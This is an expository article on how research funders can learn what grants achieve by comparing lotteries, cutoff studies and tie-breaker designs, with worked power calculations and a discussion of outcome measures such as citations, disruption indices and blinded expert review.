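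Heyard and Hottenrott (2020), in *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, came closer to a cutoff study by using review scores as well as personal traits. They examined 20,476 applications for project grants from the Swiss National Science Foundation between 2005 and 2019. They matched each funded researcher with an unfunded one from the same year who had a similar predicted chance of success and whose proposals had similar scores. Funded researchers published about one more article a year than their matches in the three years after funding, a much larger gain than Jacob and Lefgren found for the R01.

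The Swiss foundation supplies most of the country's competitive research money, so rejected applicants there, as in Norway, may have had less chance of finding other funding. But the matching does not show why one of two similarly scored proposals won and the other lost. If they came from panels with different budgets, the comparison is close to fair. If a panel preferred one for reasons the score did not capture, some of the extra articles would have appeared without the grant.

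## When does a lottery tell a funder more than a cutoff study?

With the same number of applications, a lottery gives a more precise estimate of a grant's effect than a cutoff study, and one that covers a wider range of proposals. But funders have decades of application scores and have run few lotteries, so a large cutoff study can still be more informative than a small lottery.

### What each design assumes and whom it covers

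To estimate the effect of winning a draw, an analyst has to trust the draw, the funder's records and the follow-up. A cutoff study also needs an assumption about how outcomes vary with scores. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (Kluger and Owen, 2021) describes two versions. In the continuity approach, analysts assume that average outcomes would change only gradually with the score if funding did not change, so any jump at the cutoff must come from the grant. In the local randomisation approach, they assume that funding was as good as random within some window around the cutoff, and that outcomes inside the window do not depend on the score. This last assumption would be false if higher-scoring proposals in the window tended to lead to even slightly more papers. A draw among the proposals in the window makes funding random, so the analyst does not need that assumption.

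The continuity assumption seems to work well in practice. Economists had reason to be wary, because Robert LaLonde showed in 1986 that the advanced statistical methods of the day mostly failed to reproduce the results of a randomised trial. Marginal Revolution's *Regression Discontinuity Works* (2018) describes a later test that found good agreement between cutoff estimates and randomised trials in 15 studies. This supports well-run cutoff studies, but not studies of schemes where officials move favoured applicants above the cutoff. The stronger arguments for a lottery are therefore its coverage and precision.

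A cutoff study estimates a grant's effect for applicants at the line, while a lottery estimates the average effect across its pool. If the funder has kept the scores, the lottery can also show how the effect varies with score. Suppose a grant adds 3 papers for applicants who scored 60, 2 for those who scored 70 and 1 for those who scored 80, because stronger applicants have other money. A cutoff study with the line at 70 would estimate an effect of 2 papers. A lottery among everyone from 60 to 80 would also give an average of about 2, but with enough applicants it would show that the grant adds the most papers for those with the lowest scores.

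A funder that ranks proposals and wants to know what a slightly larger budget would achieve needs the effect at the cutoff, since the extra grants would go to near misses. If it draws lots instead, the extra grants would go to random members of the pool, so it needs the average effect across the pool.

### Why a cutoff study needs more applicants

In a cutoff study, high scores and grants go together, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Suppose that outcomes follow a straight line and that the grant adds the same amount for everyone:

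Y = a + τW + bx + error

Here Y is the outcome, x is the score, W is 1 for funded applicants and 0 for the rest, and τ is the effect of the grant. Only the part of W that the score does not predict provides information about τ. If r is the correlation between score and funding, this part makes up 1 − r² of the variation in W. With N applicants and an error variance of σ², the variance of the estimate is therefore

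variance = σ² / (N × Var(W) × (1 − r²))

In a lottery among all applicants, the correlation r between review score and receiving a grant is zero. With the same number of applicants and grants, the variance of the estimated effect of funding is 1 / (1 − r²) times as large in a cutoff study as in a lottery, where r is the correlation in the cutoff study.

Suppose that half the applicants get funding and that scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with the line at zero. Coding funded applicants as +1 and unfunded applicants as −1 simplifies the arithmetic and leaves r unchanged. The average product of score and funding is then the average distance from zero, which is 1/2. The variance of the scores is 1/3 and the variance of funding is 1, so r² = (1/2)² / (1/3) = 0.75, and the inflation is 1 / 0.25 = 4. If scores are normally distributed instead, more applicants score close to the line, so r²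 falls to 2/π, or about 0.64, and the inflation falls to about 2.75.

In *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, Owen and Varian (2018) trace the figure of 2.75 to Goldberger's 1972 work and show that the factor of 4 holds at every score when the slope differs between funded and unfunded applicants. A cutoff study of 400 applicants is then as precise as a lottery with 100, and with equal numbers its confidence interval is twice as wide.

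In this simple model, the cutoff study's disadvantage is smaller when few applicants get grants. With evenly spread scores and a fifth of applicants funded, r² is 0.48 and the inflation is only 1.9. But that figure relies on a straight line fitted to applicants far from the cutoff, which analysts seldom trust. If they allow for a separate curve on each side of the cutoff, Owen and Varian's formulas imply that a cutoff study with half the applicants funded needs 9 times as many applicants as a simple lottery comparison, rather than 4 times as many.

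Most modern cutoff studies discard data by giving weight only to applicants near the line. Kluger and Owen compared a cutoff with a lottery around the same line, using local methods for both. With a common weighting scheme, the lottery reduced the mean squared error at the line by a factor of 2.27. This error shrinks in proportion to N^(-4/5), where N is the number of applicants, so the cutoff study would need 2.27^(5/4), or about 2.8, times as many applicants to match the lottery's error.

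An analyst of a lottery can use everyone in the pool, so in practice a cutoff study can need a sample much more than 2.8 times as large. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* used data from four published education studies and found that a cutoff study needed between 9 and 17 times as many schools or students as a randomised trial. The main reason was the width of the window chosen around the cutoff.

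If those multiples held for grants, the 660 or so applications in a single British Academy draw would provide as much information as about 6,000 to 11,000 in a cutoff study. The Norwegian study had 13,474, so one round of a large lottery could come close to matching a very large cutoff study. New Zealand's lottery, over seven years of draws, provided only about as much information as 51 proposals split evenly between winners and losers. That would correspond to 460 to 870 applications in a cutoff study, which many funders already have in their files.

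### Funding the top, rejecting the bottom and drawing the middle

A funder can combine a cutoff with a lottery by funding the highest-scoring applicants, rejecting the lowest-scoring ones and drawing lots among those in between. This is called a tie-breaker design. Campbell described the narrowest version in 1969, with a draw only among applicants tied exactly at the cutoff. In 1975, Boruch extended the draw to applicants whose scores are too close for the measurement to reliably tell apart.

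Owen and Varian worked out how precision depends on the size of the draw. Suppose again that scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and that half the applicants get grants. The funder draws lots, at even odds, among those who score within D of zero, so D is also the share of applicants who enter the draw. Applicants in the draw contribute nothing to the link between score and funding. The average product of the two falls from 1/2 to (1 − D²)/2, and the inflation becomes

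1 / (1 − 0.75 × (1 − D²)²)

The draw also lowers the average score of the funded applicants from 1/2 to (1 − D²)/2, so the funder loses a share D² of the advantage in scores it would have had by funding the top half.

| Share of applicants in the draw (D) | Inflation of the variance | Share of the score advantage given up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure cutoff) | 4.00 | 0% |
| 10% | 3.77 | 1% |
| 25% | 2.93 | 6% |
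| 50% | 1.73 | 25% |
| 75% | 1.17 | 56% |
| 100% (pure lottery) | 1.00 | 100% |

On these figures, a moderate draw is a good compromise. Putting the middle half of applicants into a draw cuts the variance by 57 percent and gives up a quarter of the score advantage. Going from there to a full lottery gives up the other three quarters and cuts the variance by a smaller amount. A very small draw barely improves on a cutoff.

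Owen and Varian derive the best size for the draw when a funder can put a value on the information, but they admit that few could. They suggest that a funder instead choose the smallest draw that provides a fixed share of a full lottery's precision. To get half that precision, the funder in this example would put 43 percent of applicants in the draw and give up 18 percent of the score advantage.

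A partial lottery with bypass is a tie-breaker design, although funders seldom adopt it to measure anything. Entrants usually have a less than even chance of winning, and the lottery rarely covers the middle of the scores. The next table shows how this affects the evidence from the hypothetical call with 100 proposals and 20 grants. It measures information as winners × losers / entries, so a lottery among all 100 proposals would provide 20 × 80 / 100 = 16 units. The right-hand column adds information from the proposals that reviewers funded or rejected outright, assuming evenly spread scores and the straight-line model above.

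| How the funder awards the 20 grants | Information from the draw alone | Information from the draw and the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 by score, no draw | 0 | 8.3 |
| Tie-break: 16 outright, 10 proposals draw for 4 | 2.4 | 8.5 |
| Bypass: 5 outright, 55 proposals draw for 15 | 10.9 | 13.0 |
| Threshold: 60 proposals draw for 20 | 13.3 | 14.1 |

Keeping the scores adds about a fifth to the information from the draw with bypass. In the tie-break, it more than triples the information, but nearly all of that would have been available without a draw. A funder that wants to learn from its lottery should therefore prefer a wide draw and store every proposal's score, including the scores of proposals that never entered the draw.

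The evidence from the draw is more trustworthy than the rest because it is free of selection bias in expectation, while the rest depends on the straight line and on a constant effect. An analyst can report the estimate from the draw alone and then the combined one. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the straight line is probably wrong or the grant works differently outside the pool. Kluger and Owen mention a common rule of thumb that avoids the problem by leaving out anyone whose chance of funding was below 10 or above 90 percent.

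Owen and Varian suggest a small change that would bring the outright winners into the experiment. The funder could give its favourite proposals a chance of, say, 95 percent instead of certain funding, and give the weakest a 5 percent chance. The analyst could then estimate the grant's effect on the top proposals without any assumption about lines, but only after many calls, because so few of them would lose. The funder would also have to turn away one outstanding proposal in 20, which reviewers might find hard to accept.

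### Odds that depend on the score

When fewer than half of applicants can win, as in almost every grant scheme, even odds in the middle band are not always best. Li and Owen (2022) show in *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* that other odds can give more precise estimates of the two fitted lines without lowering the average score of those funded. They rule out odds that fall as scores rise, which would be unfair and would reward people for scoring badly. Under that condition, two levels of odds are enough: one chance for everyone below some score and a higher chance for everyone above it.

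In a call with 100 proposals, a funder could give the 20 best a 60 percent chance and the other 80 a 10 percent chance. It would expect to fund 12 from the first group and 8 from the second. The average winner would be at the 70th percentile of scores, the same as in an equal-odds draw among the best 60. But because every proposal could either win or lose, the estimate of funding's effect would cover all 100. Few funders would give any chance to proposals that reviewers consider unfundable, so a realistic version would set two levels of odds within the fundable group.

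Goldberg and colleagues vary the odds for a different reason, to limit how much one review can change an applicant's chance of an award. Their method, the Clipped Linear Lottery, multiplies each score by a fixed slope and adds the same constant to every result. The total is the applicant's chance, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The constant is chosen so that the chances add up to the number of awards.

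If four proposals have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and there are two awards and a slope of 2, the constant is −0.6 and the chances of an award are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. If a reviewer then raises the second proposal's score from 0.4 to 0.5, its chance rises to 0.3 and the third proposal's falls to 0.7. A steeper slope makes the lottery more like an ordinary ranking, and a flatter one makes it more like an equal draw.

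The reason to use smooth odds is fairness between applicants with almost equal reviews, since smooth odds do not by themselves make the estimate more precise. Owen and Varian found that when half the applicants win, a sliding scale offers no advantage over three tiers with the same average score among the funded. Proposals with a chance near 0 or 1 also provide little information, because nearly all proposals with similar odds get the same result.

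The evaluation depends on the funder knowing and recording the odds. The analyst can then weight winners and losers by their chances, even when the odds are unequal. For example, 20 higher-scoring proposals might each have a 75 percent chance and 20 lower-scoring ones a 25 percent chance.

| Group | Winners | Losers | Winners' mean papers | Losers' mean papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring | 15 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
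| Lower-scoring | 5 | 15 | 6 | 3 |

Weighting gives an average effect of 2 papers, from 1 in the higher-scoring group and 3 in the lower-scoring one.

Known odds also let the analyst estimate what other selection rules would have achieved with the same applicants. If the funder had given all 20 grants to the higher-scoring group, the 40 researchers would have published 20 × 8 + 20 × 3 = 220 papers. An equal draw would have led to about 240, and funding only the lower-scoring group to 260. In this example, funding by score produces the most papers per grantee, 8, but the fewest papers overall. A cutoff study could not have shown this, because it has no funded applicants with low scores and no unfunded applicants with high ones.

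### What does randomising cost?

The usual objection to a lottery is that it passes over better work. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) provides some evidence for this objection from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects. The study mainly examined the "golden ticket", a rule that lets one reviewer save a proposal the rest of the panel would reject, but it also compared a ranking with a lottery.

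Wang used 10,625 papers that the conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024 to examine what would have happened if it had accepted 10 percent more papers each year. After two years, the rejected papers with the highest average reviewer scores stood 6.63 percentile points higher in their year's citation ranking than papers chosen at random (95 percent interval 4.11 to 8.66), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. With only 1 percent more places, the difference was 10.69 points.

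Citation records were available for only 69.8 percent of the rejected papers. Under three assumptions about the rest, the advantage ranged from about 5 to 10 points, so the missing papers would have to be quite unusual to reverse the result. Average citations may also be the wrong measure for a funder that hopes for rare breakthroughs. Wang did not test whether the ranking identified more breakthroughs.

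The makeup of the pool matters more to funders. Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, including those that every reviewer disliked, whereas a funder normally removes weak proposals before its draw. Suppose scores run evenly from 0 to 100. The top tenth averages 95 and the whole field averages 50, a gap of 45 points. If reviewers first reject the lowest 40 percent, the remaining pool averages 70 and the gap shrinks to 25 points. If citations rise steadily with scores, the advantage of ranking over drawing lots also shrinks to a little over half its original size.

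Even a large advantage would not show that a lottery wastes money, because Wang's comparison looks at which papers were better and does not estimate what funding adds. In Owen and Varian's model, a draw lowers total output only if the grant's effect rises with the score. If the grant helps everyone equally, total output is the same whoever gets it. If strong applicants can easily find other money, drawing lots may even raise total output, as in the example with 40 researchers.

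Defenders of lotteries reply that grant scores near the funding line are too noisy to rank proposals. Several studies that Wang reviews support this claim. Graves and colleagues reanalysed 2,705 Australian applications, 620 of them funded, and found that 59 percent of the funded ones would sometimes have lost with a different set of reviewers. In a study by Mayo and colleagues, the top-ranked proposal would have missed the cutoff between 9 and 35 percent of the time, depending on which two reviewers assessed it. In Finland, two panels scored the same 65 proposals and agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

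Heyard and colleagues found similar disagreement within Swiss fellowship panels. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of the panel members' scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.50. They also cite a calculation that it could take 100 or more reviewers per proposal to reliably detect small differences between proposals. However, the Swiss figures appear to describe a single member's score, and averaging removes much of the noise. If one member's score has a reliability of 0.33, the average of 14 members' scores would have a reliability of about 0.87. The Finnish result is more worrying because it comes from comparing whole panels after discussion.

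Review scores also poorly predict the later success of funded projects. Among 6,873 grants from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the reviewers' ranking was barely better than chance at identifying which would produce a highly cited paper. But these grants had all scored well, so the result cannot show whether reviewers can recognise a bad proposal. A better test came when economic stimulus money let the institute fund 165 grants that had missed its usual cutoff. Their citations per dollar did not differ clearly from those of 458 grants that had met it. Together with Wang's result, this suggests that reviewers can separate weak work from good work but have much more trouble ranking the good work. If so, a lottery would lower the quality of funded research much less if reviewers first screened out weak applications.

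Noise in review scores does not by itself justify a lottery. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* proves that if a funder fully trusts a probability model of how scores relate to quality, some fixed choice of proposals always does at least as well on average as a lottery. The Swiss foundation bases its draw on such a model, so on its own assumptions it may do slightly worse on average by drawing lots.

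The argument changes if the funder doesn't trust any such model and wants protection against the worst case. Suppose three proposals have overlapping ranges of plausible quality and there is one award. Any fixed choice might be wrong, but an equal draw guarantees the best proposal a one-in-three chance. Learning what grants do is a separate reason to randomise, and it applies even to a funder that trusts its model completely.

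Noisy scores help cutoff studies too. If luck in the choice of reviewers largely decides who lands just above the line, narrow winners are similar to near misses, and both groups include a wider range of applicants than they would if scores were precise. This makes the cutoff estimate more believable and more widely applicable. The estimate is still less precise than a lottery's, because precision falls the more closely funding follows the score, and at a strict cutoff funding follows the score exactly, even if the score is meaningless.

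## How many applications does a clear answer take?

A lottery with New Zealand's design would need about 720 researchers to reliably detect a 20 percent rise in publications, and about 5,200 to detect a 7 percent rise. The actual trial had 88. A scheme as large as the British Academy's could detect a 20 percent rise within two rounds, but detecting small effects and rare breakthroughs would take many more rounds or several funders working together.

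Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Evaluators usually aim for at least 80 percent. When a study with much less power finds no effect, readers can't tell whether the grants had no effect or the study was too small to detect one.

If a funder could hold the same draw many times, the estimated effect would vary with who won. The standard error measures how much it would vary. Analysts conventionally count an effect as detected at the 5 percent level when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, they would detect it in only about half the draws. For them to detect it in 80 percent of draws, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors, because 80 percent of a normal distribution lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, and 1.96 + 0.84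 = 2.8.

### From the New Zealand interval to a sample size

HERC reports a 95 percent interval of 0.67 to 1.39 for the rate ratio of publications in the New Zealand trial. In natural logarithms, which turn ratios into differences, the interval runs from −0.400 to 0.329. Its width is 2 × 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.730 / 3.92 = 0.186. A 20 percent rise in publications is 0.182 on the same scale, slightly less than one standard error.

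The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of researchers, so the number needed for 80 percent power is

researchers needed = 88 × (2.8 × 0.186 / ln R)²

where R is the true rate ratio.

| True rise in publications | Power with 88 researchers | Researchers needed for 80 percent power |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 150 |
| 20% | 17% | 720 |
| 10% | 8% | 2,600 |
| 7% | 7% | 5,200 |

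These figures are arithmetic from the published interval and do not come from the trial's authors. They treat the credible interval as an ordinary confidence interval and assume that a larger trial would have the same split between winners and losers, length of follow-up and spread of outcomes.

Jacob and Lefgren estimated gains of 7 percent from R01 grants and 20 percent from postdoctoral fellowships in the United States, so increases of these sizes are realistic targets.

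A funder may instead want to show that a grant makes no difference worth paying for. The analyst then has to say in advance which differences would be too small to matter and check that the data rule out anything larger, because failing to detect an effect is not enough. Wang did this with a margin of 5 percentile points in citation rank. With 10 percent more places at the conference, choosing papers that had one unusually enthusiastic reviewer was equivalent to a lottery within that margin, but the data could not establish equivalence with only 5 percent more. If grants truly had no effect, a lottery like New Zealand's would need about 790 researchers for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a change in publications by a factor of 1.2 or more in either direction.

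### What drives the number

For an outcome that the analyst compares by averages, the number of proposals needed in the draw is

entries needed = 7.85 × σ² / (δ² × q × (1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, δ is the true effect of winning, q is the share of entries that win, and 7.85 is the square of the unrounded value of 2.8. Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the number of entries needed. If 20 percent of the losers find equivalent funding from other sources, the effect of winning the draw falls by a fifth and the study needs 56 percent more entries.

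The split between winners and losers matters less unless it is extreme. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a funder needs 785 entries if half of them win, 883 if a third win, 1,226 if a fifth win and 2,180 if a tenth win. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, recommends odds as close to even as possible in its guide *Power Calculations Research Funding Lottery*, and adds that a larger total sample still helps. But if the number of awards is fixed, extra losers help less and less. However many losers it has, a study with 240 winners can't give a more precise estimate than one with 480 winners and 480 losers.

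Following researchers for longer narrows the interval only slightly when they publish often. Suppose that half of the 88 New Zealand researchers won, that they averaged 15 papers each, and that each person's papers appeared at random around a steady personal rate. Random timing would then account for about 9 percent of the variance behind the published interval, and lasting differences between researchers would account for the rest. Doubling the follow-up would halve the variance from random timing and cut the total variance by about 4 percent.

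The stronger reason to wait is that a grant's effect takes time to appear. A grant might, for example, add nothing for two years, raise output by 30 percent for the next four, and add nothing after that.

| Years of follow-up | Average rise in publications | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 1,230 |
| 6 | 20% | 720 |
| 12 | 10% | 2,600 |

Waiting until year 6 instead of year 4 reduces the number of researchers needed for a clear answer by about 500. But waiting until year 12 dilutes the effect, because the count then includes years in which the grant did nothing. A funder can avoid this by deciding in advance to count only papers from the years when it expects an effect.

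Rare successes are much harder to study than publication counts. Suppose that 1 percent of unfunded proposals lead to a breakthrough and that a grant triples the rate to 3 percent. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is

proposals in each group = 7.85 × [0.03 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.99] / (0.03 − 0.01)² ≈ 765

Even with 765 proposals in each group, the study would compare about 23 breakthroughs with about 8. If the grant raised the breakthrough rate from 1 to 1.5 percent, each group would need about 7,700 proposals. The New Zealand figures imply that detecting a 50 percent rise in publications would take only about 150 researchers in total. Nearly everyone who publishes at all adds information about the publication rate, whereas 99 percent of unfunded proposals would add a zero to the breakthrough count.

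### Why a trial of procedures needs more applications

Stafford and colleagues conclude that randomised trials in research funding may be less practical and more expensive than they first appear, largely because of sample size. In the trials they consider, which compare a lottery with a committee, the sample depends on what the funder wants to measure. They imagine a call with 100 applications, three investigators and four reviews per application, and a success rate of 10 percent. This would provide 300 people for a study of who applies and 400 reviews for a study of reviewers' workload, but only 10 awards for a study of how productive the funded projects are.

 

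A draw among applicants needs fewer applications, because the losers provide outcomes too. The British health research trial that Stafford and colleagues outline would need 1,320 applications, whereas a draw with the same target effect and power, in which a fifth of applications win, would need about 410. The draw could not use that trial's outcome, the benefit to patients, because projects that never took place have no patients. A trial of grants has to measure something that winners and losers both have, such as later publications or income.

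Neither kind of trial has to be expensive. Stafford and colleagues suggest that theirs might cost about £1 million. Drug-industry trials cost roughly £30,000 per participant and publicly funded British health trials about £3,000, but the participants in a funding trial are applications. The grants add nothing to the cost because the funder would have awarded that money anyway. Time is the greater obstacle, so Stafford and colleagues recommend that funders collaborate and consider outcomes they can measure early.

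### Getting more from the same draw

Adding applicants is not always the best way to raise power. *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (2024) estimates that doubling the sample of every randomised trial in leading economics journals would have raised average power by only 7.2 percentage points. It advises funders to sponsor better experiments as well as larger ones. With twice as many applicants, the New Zealand trial's power to detect a 20 percent gain would have been 28 percent instead of 17 percent, still far too low.

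Adjusting for researchers' earlier output is probably the easiest improvement, since it requires little beyond collecting publication records from before the draw. If the correlation between earlier and later output is r, the adjustment removes a share r² of the variance in later output. With a correlation of 0.7, the required sample falls from 720 researchers to about 370, provided the New Zealand estimate did not already include a similar adjustment. The method works well when lasting differences between researchers cause most of the variance. It helps less with early-career applicants, who have short records.

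Measuring a less variable outcome can reduce the number of applications needed even further. In *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, the award made no measurable difference to publications but was associated with a rise of 0.6 standard deviations in total research income. A lottery with equal numbers of winners and losers could detect an income effect that large with about 90 people. Some of the difference may be selection bias, so a cautious funder would plan for a smaller effect. Later income also may not be the outcome the funder wants to improve.

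Citations are a particular problem because a few papers can account for most of the variation. Ranking papers by percentile, as Wang did, limits the influence of any one paper, but it also makes a historic discovery count for little more than a very good paper. A funder that keeps raw citation counts should check whether its confidence intervals are reliable. *Studentized inference in randomized experiments when a few units dominate the outcome* (2026) demonstrates this check on medical and customer spending data. The check assumes a particular effect, uses it to fill in what each person would have spent in the other group, and repeats the random assignment 100,000 times to see how often the interval contains the assumed effect. A funder could run the same check on past applicants before its first lottery.

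Pooling rounds adds entries without changing the scheme, but it takes years and assumes that an average over those years is still useful. It also adds fewer people than entries. The British Academy's *Small Research Grants FAQs 2025 2026* (2025) allows one application per person per round, but people can apply again in later rounds. If 100 people enter both of two draws with 720 entries each, the draws contain 1,340 people, not 1,440. The mix of applicants may also change, since the Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026* announces a new resubmission policy.

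Pooling data across funders is faster. The funders need a shared protocol that fixes the outcome, the years of follow-up and how to treat losers who find other money, and the analysis must still compare winners with losers within each draw. RoRI has already combined application records from several funders, so the data-sharing is feasible. Stafford and colleagues warn that five more years of small pilots may never add up to compelling evidence. Small lotteries could provide that evidence if funders measured the same things in each one and published every result.

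Grants may also work better in some schemes than in others. Suppose that five funders pool their draws and that the true effect varies between schemes with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the log scale. To estimate the average effect across all schemes of this kind, not just their own five, they would need about 1,360 researchers instead of 720 to detect a 20 percent gain. They could not reliably detect a 7 percent gain with any number of researchers, because five schemes are too few to estimate the average precisely enough. Detecting a gain that small would take at least 18 funders.

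### A scheme with 1,200 applications a round

The British Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications in its 2025–26 round of Small Research Grants, and 212 from 1,200 in the previous round. About 60 percent of applications pass the quality threshold, so a round with 1,200 applications and 240 awards puts about 720 proposals in the draw, and about 480 of them lose. The roughly 480 applications that fail the threshold can't be added to the group that lost the draw, because that would bring back selection bias.

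The next table shows what such a scheme could detect with 80 percent power. The first comparison for later funding uses figures from Science|Business. It reports that, in RoRI's data, 26 percent of applicants who won early-career grants later won more funding, compared with 15 percent of applicants who had missed out on those grants. The second comparison assumes that the grant caused only half of that gap.

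| True effect of winning the draw | Entries needed | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Publications rise by 20% | 810 | 1.1 |
| Publications rise by 7% | 5,900 | 8.2 |
| Share winning later funding rises from 15% to 26% | 500 | 0.7 |
| Share winning later funding rises from 15% to 20.5% | 1,770 | 2.5 |
| Breakthrough rate rises from 1% to 3% | 2,000 | 2.8 |
| Breakthrough rate rises from 1% to 1.5% | 18,600 | 26 |

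The publication figures assume that half of the New Zealand researchers won and that output varies as much among the Academy's applicants as it did among those researchers. If scholars in the humanities and social sciences publish one paper a year instead of four, the extra randomness would raise the numbers needed by about a quarter. Adjusting for earlier output would lower them. If earlier and later output had a correlation of 0.7, detecting a 7 percent rise would take 4.2 rounds instead of 8.2.

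The smaller publication effect is probably the better one to plan for. An R01 worth $1.7 million raised output by about 7 percent, so it would be surprising if £10,000 raised it by 20 percent, unless the Academy's applicants have very little other money. The scheme should therefore give a fairly clear answer on later funding long before one on publications.

### Why large effects in small trials are suspect

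If a grant raised publications by 20 percent and many funders ran trials the size of New Zealand's, about one in six trials would find a statistically significant rise. An estimate would have to be at least 44 percent to be significant, more than twice the true rise, and the significant estimates would average about 59 percent. If the true rise were only 7 percent, fewer trials would find a significant rise, but their estimates would still average about 56 percent. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about the size of the real effect from the size of a significant estimate in a trial this small.

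Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this exaggeration a magnitude error and a significant estimate in the wrong direction a sign error. In their example of a study with 6 percent power, cited in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026), significant estimates averaged 9.7 times the true effect, and 24 percent had the wrong sign.

The guide also describes how an inflated estimate can make the next study too small. A funder that believed the 59 percent figure would calculate that about 110 researchers were enough for a follow-up. If the true gain were 20 percent, that follow-up would have a 20 percent chance of detecting it. The study would probably miss the gain, which would look like evidence that the first result was a fluke or that the grants had stopped working.

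Gelman and Carlin recommend planning a study with plausible effect sizes from outside it, and they consider finding those the hardest part. For research grants, the cutoff estimate of 7 percent for the R01 implies a sample of 5,200 researchers, while the estimate of 57 percent in Norway implies about 120. A funder that can't tell which is closer to its own case should plan for the smaller effect. It should also publish the result whatever it is, because averaging more trials will not remove the exaggeration if only the significant ones are published.

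## Which outcomes show whether speculative research paid off?

The most useful evidence is probably a count of exceptionally successful papers after about ten years, combined with ratings from experts who do not know which researchers won the draw. Publication counts are available early but favor safe work, and citations to unusual work take years to build up. No single outcome can show whether speculative research paid off, and even a clear effect on all of these would not settle it, because the answer also depends on what a success is worth and what the grants cost.

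### Publications and citations

A publication count shows that a researcher was active, and it is available to funders within a few years. But it is a poor measure of speculative work, because a risky project may produce nothing publishable for a long time, and because it counts a discovery the same as a routine result. It can also greatly understate differences in quality. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents a study of NIH grants from 1980 to 2008. Grants with review scores one standard deviation worse had 7 percent fewer publications, 15 percent fewer citations and 19 percent fewer high-impact publications.

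Citations show how much other researchers use a paper, but recognition of unusual work comes late. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) found in *Bias against novelty in science* that novel papers had more variable citation counts than other papers and appeared in journals with lower impact factors. According to a summary of the study on VoxEU, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited over periods shorter than three years, but more likely from the fourth year, and their advantage kept growing. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to show an advantage.

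A grant that moved its winners into more novel work could therefore look harmful after two years and successful after ten. Analysts should also count citations from every field, because the novel papers were highly cited in other fields but not in their own.

### Measures of novelty and disruption

Software can score a paper's novelty as soon as the paper appears, by comparing its text with earlier work. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested ten such systems by changing the earlier papers that each system used for comparison. Adding a copy of the paper to that set, for example, should lower its novelty score. Some systems reliably detected copies and paraphrases but did much worse when the same ideas were scattered across several earlier papers. None did well on all the tests. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026)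 proposes another measure but acknowledges that the scores do not fully match peers' judgement and cannot replace it.

The disruption index uses citations instead of text:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. A disruption index near 1 means later researchers cite the paper instead of the work it built on. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, give a score of 0.96 for Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA and −0.017 for a 1999 paper from the Human Genome Project, although the two have similar numbers of citations. They also report a survey in which 20 scholars nominated papers that had disrupted or consolidated their fields. The index would rank a nominated disruptive paper above a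 nominated consolidating one about 83 percent of the time.

The index is much less convincing for ordinary papers than for famous ones, which are an easy test. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper with only three relevant citing papers scores 0.33 if two cite it without its references and one cites it with them. In the data they reanalysed, Iraq (57.5 percent) and Nigeria (56 percent) had the largest shares of disruptive articles, while China had 26.9 percent. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) adds that papers with very few references tend to score too high, and that a paper with none automatically gets the maximum.

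A lottery would remove part of this problem, because winners and losers in the same draw should have similar referencing habits before the grant. But if the grant led winners to write papers with shorter reference lists, their scores could rise even if the work was no more original. The index also takes a long time to settle. Lin and colleagues describe a dispute in which large teams looked more disruptive than small ones over five years, but less disruptive once the period reached about ten.

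### Blinded expert judgement

Experts can recognise a promising result before it has collected citations, and they can give credit for a well-run failure that saves others from repeating it. A lottery study could ask each winner and loser for their two best pieces of work since the draw, remove the names and any mention of funding, and have experts rate them. Limiting the number of pieces stops a long publication list from influencing the ratings. In a small field, some experts will still guess who did the work.

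Evaluators have used expert review to assess high-risk grants before. *An Outcome Evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award Program* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) combined it with citation analysis to compare five groups of researchers. An NIH briefing lists 35 award holders and a set of unfunded finalists among these groups. The finalists were a sensible comparison group, but applicants who lost a lottery would be a better one because reviewers had not preferred the winners to them.

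The main weakness of expert ratings is that experts disagree. Suppose a single rating has a reliability of one third, about what Swiss fellowship reviewers achieved when scoring proposals. If one expert rated each researcher, the study would need three times as many researchers as with perfectly reliable ratings. Averaging five experts' ratings of each researcher would reduce this to 1.4 times.

Software may eventually make it cheaper to rate the novelty of papers. In the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, 30 teams tried to predict how experts would rate the novelty of 37,480 papers, using a benchmark built from the judgements of over 41,000 experts. Anajama (2026), in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project*, reports that the winning AI system came closest to the experts' ratings, but this does not show that the system is accurate enough to replace experts.

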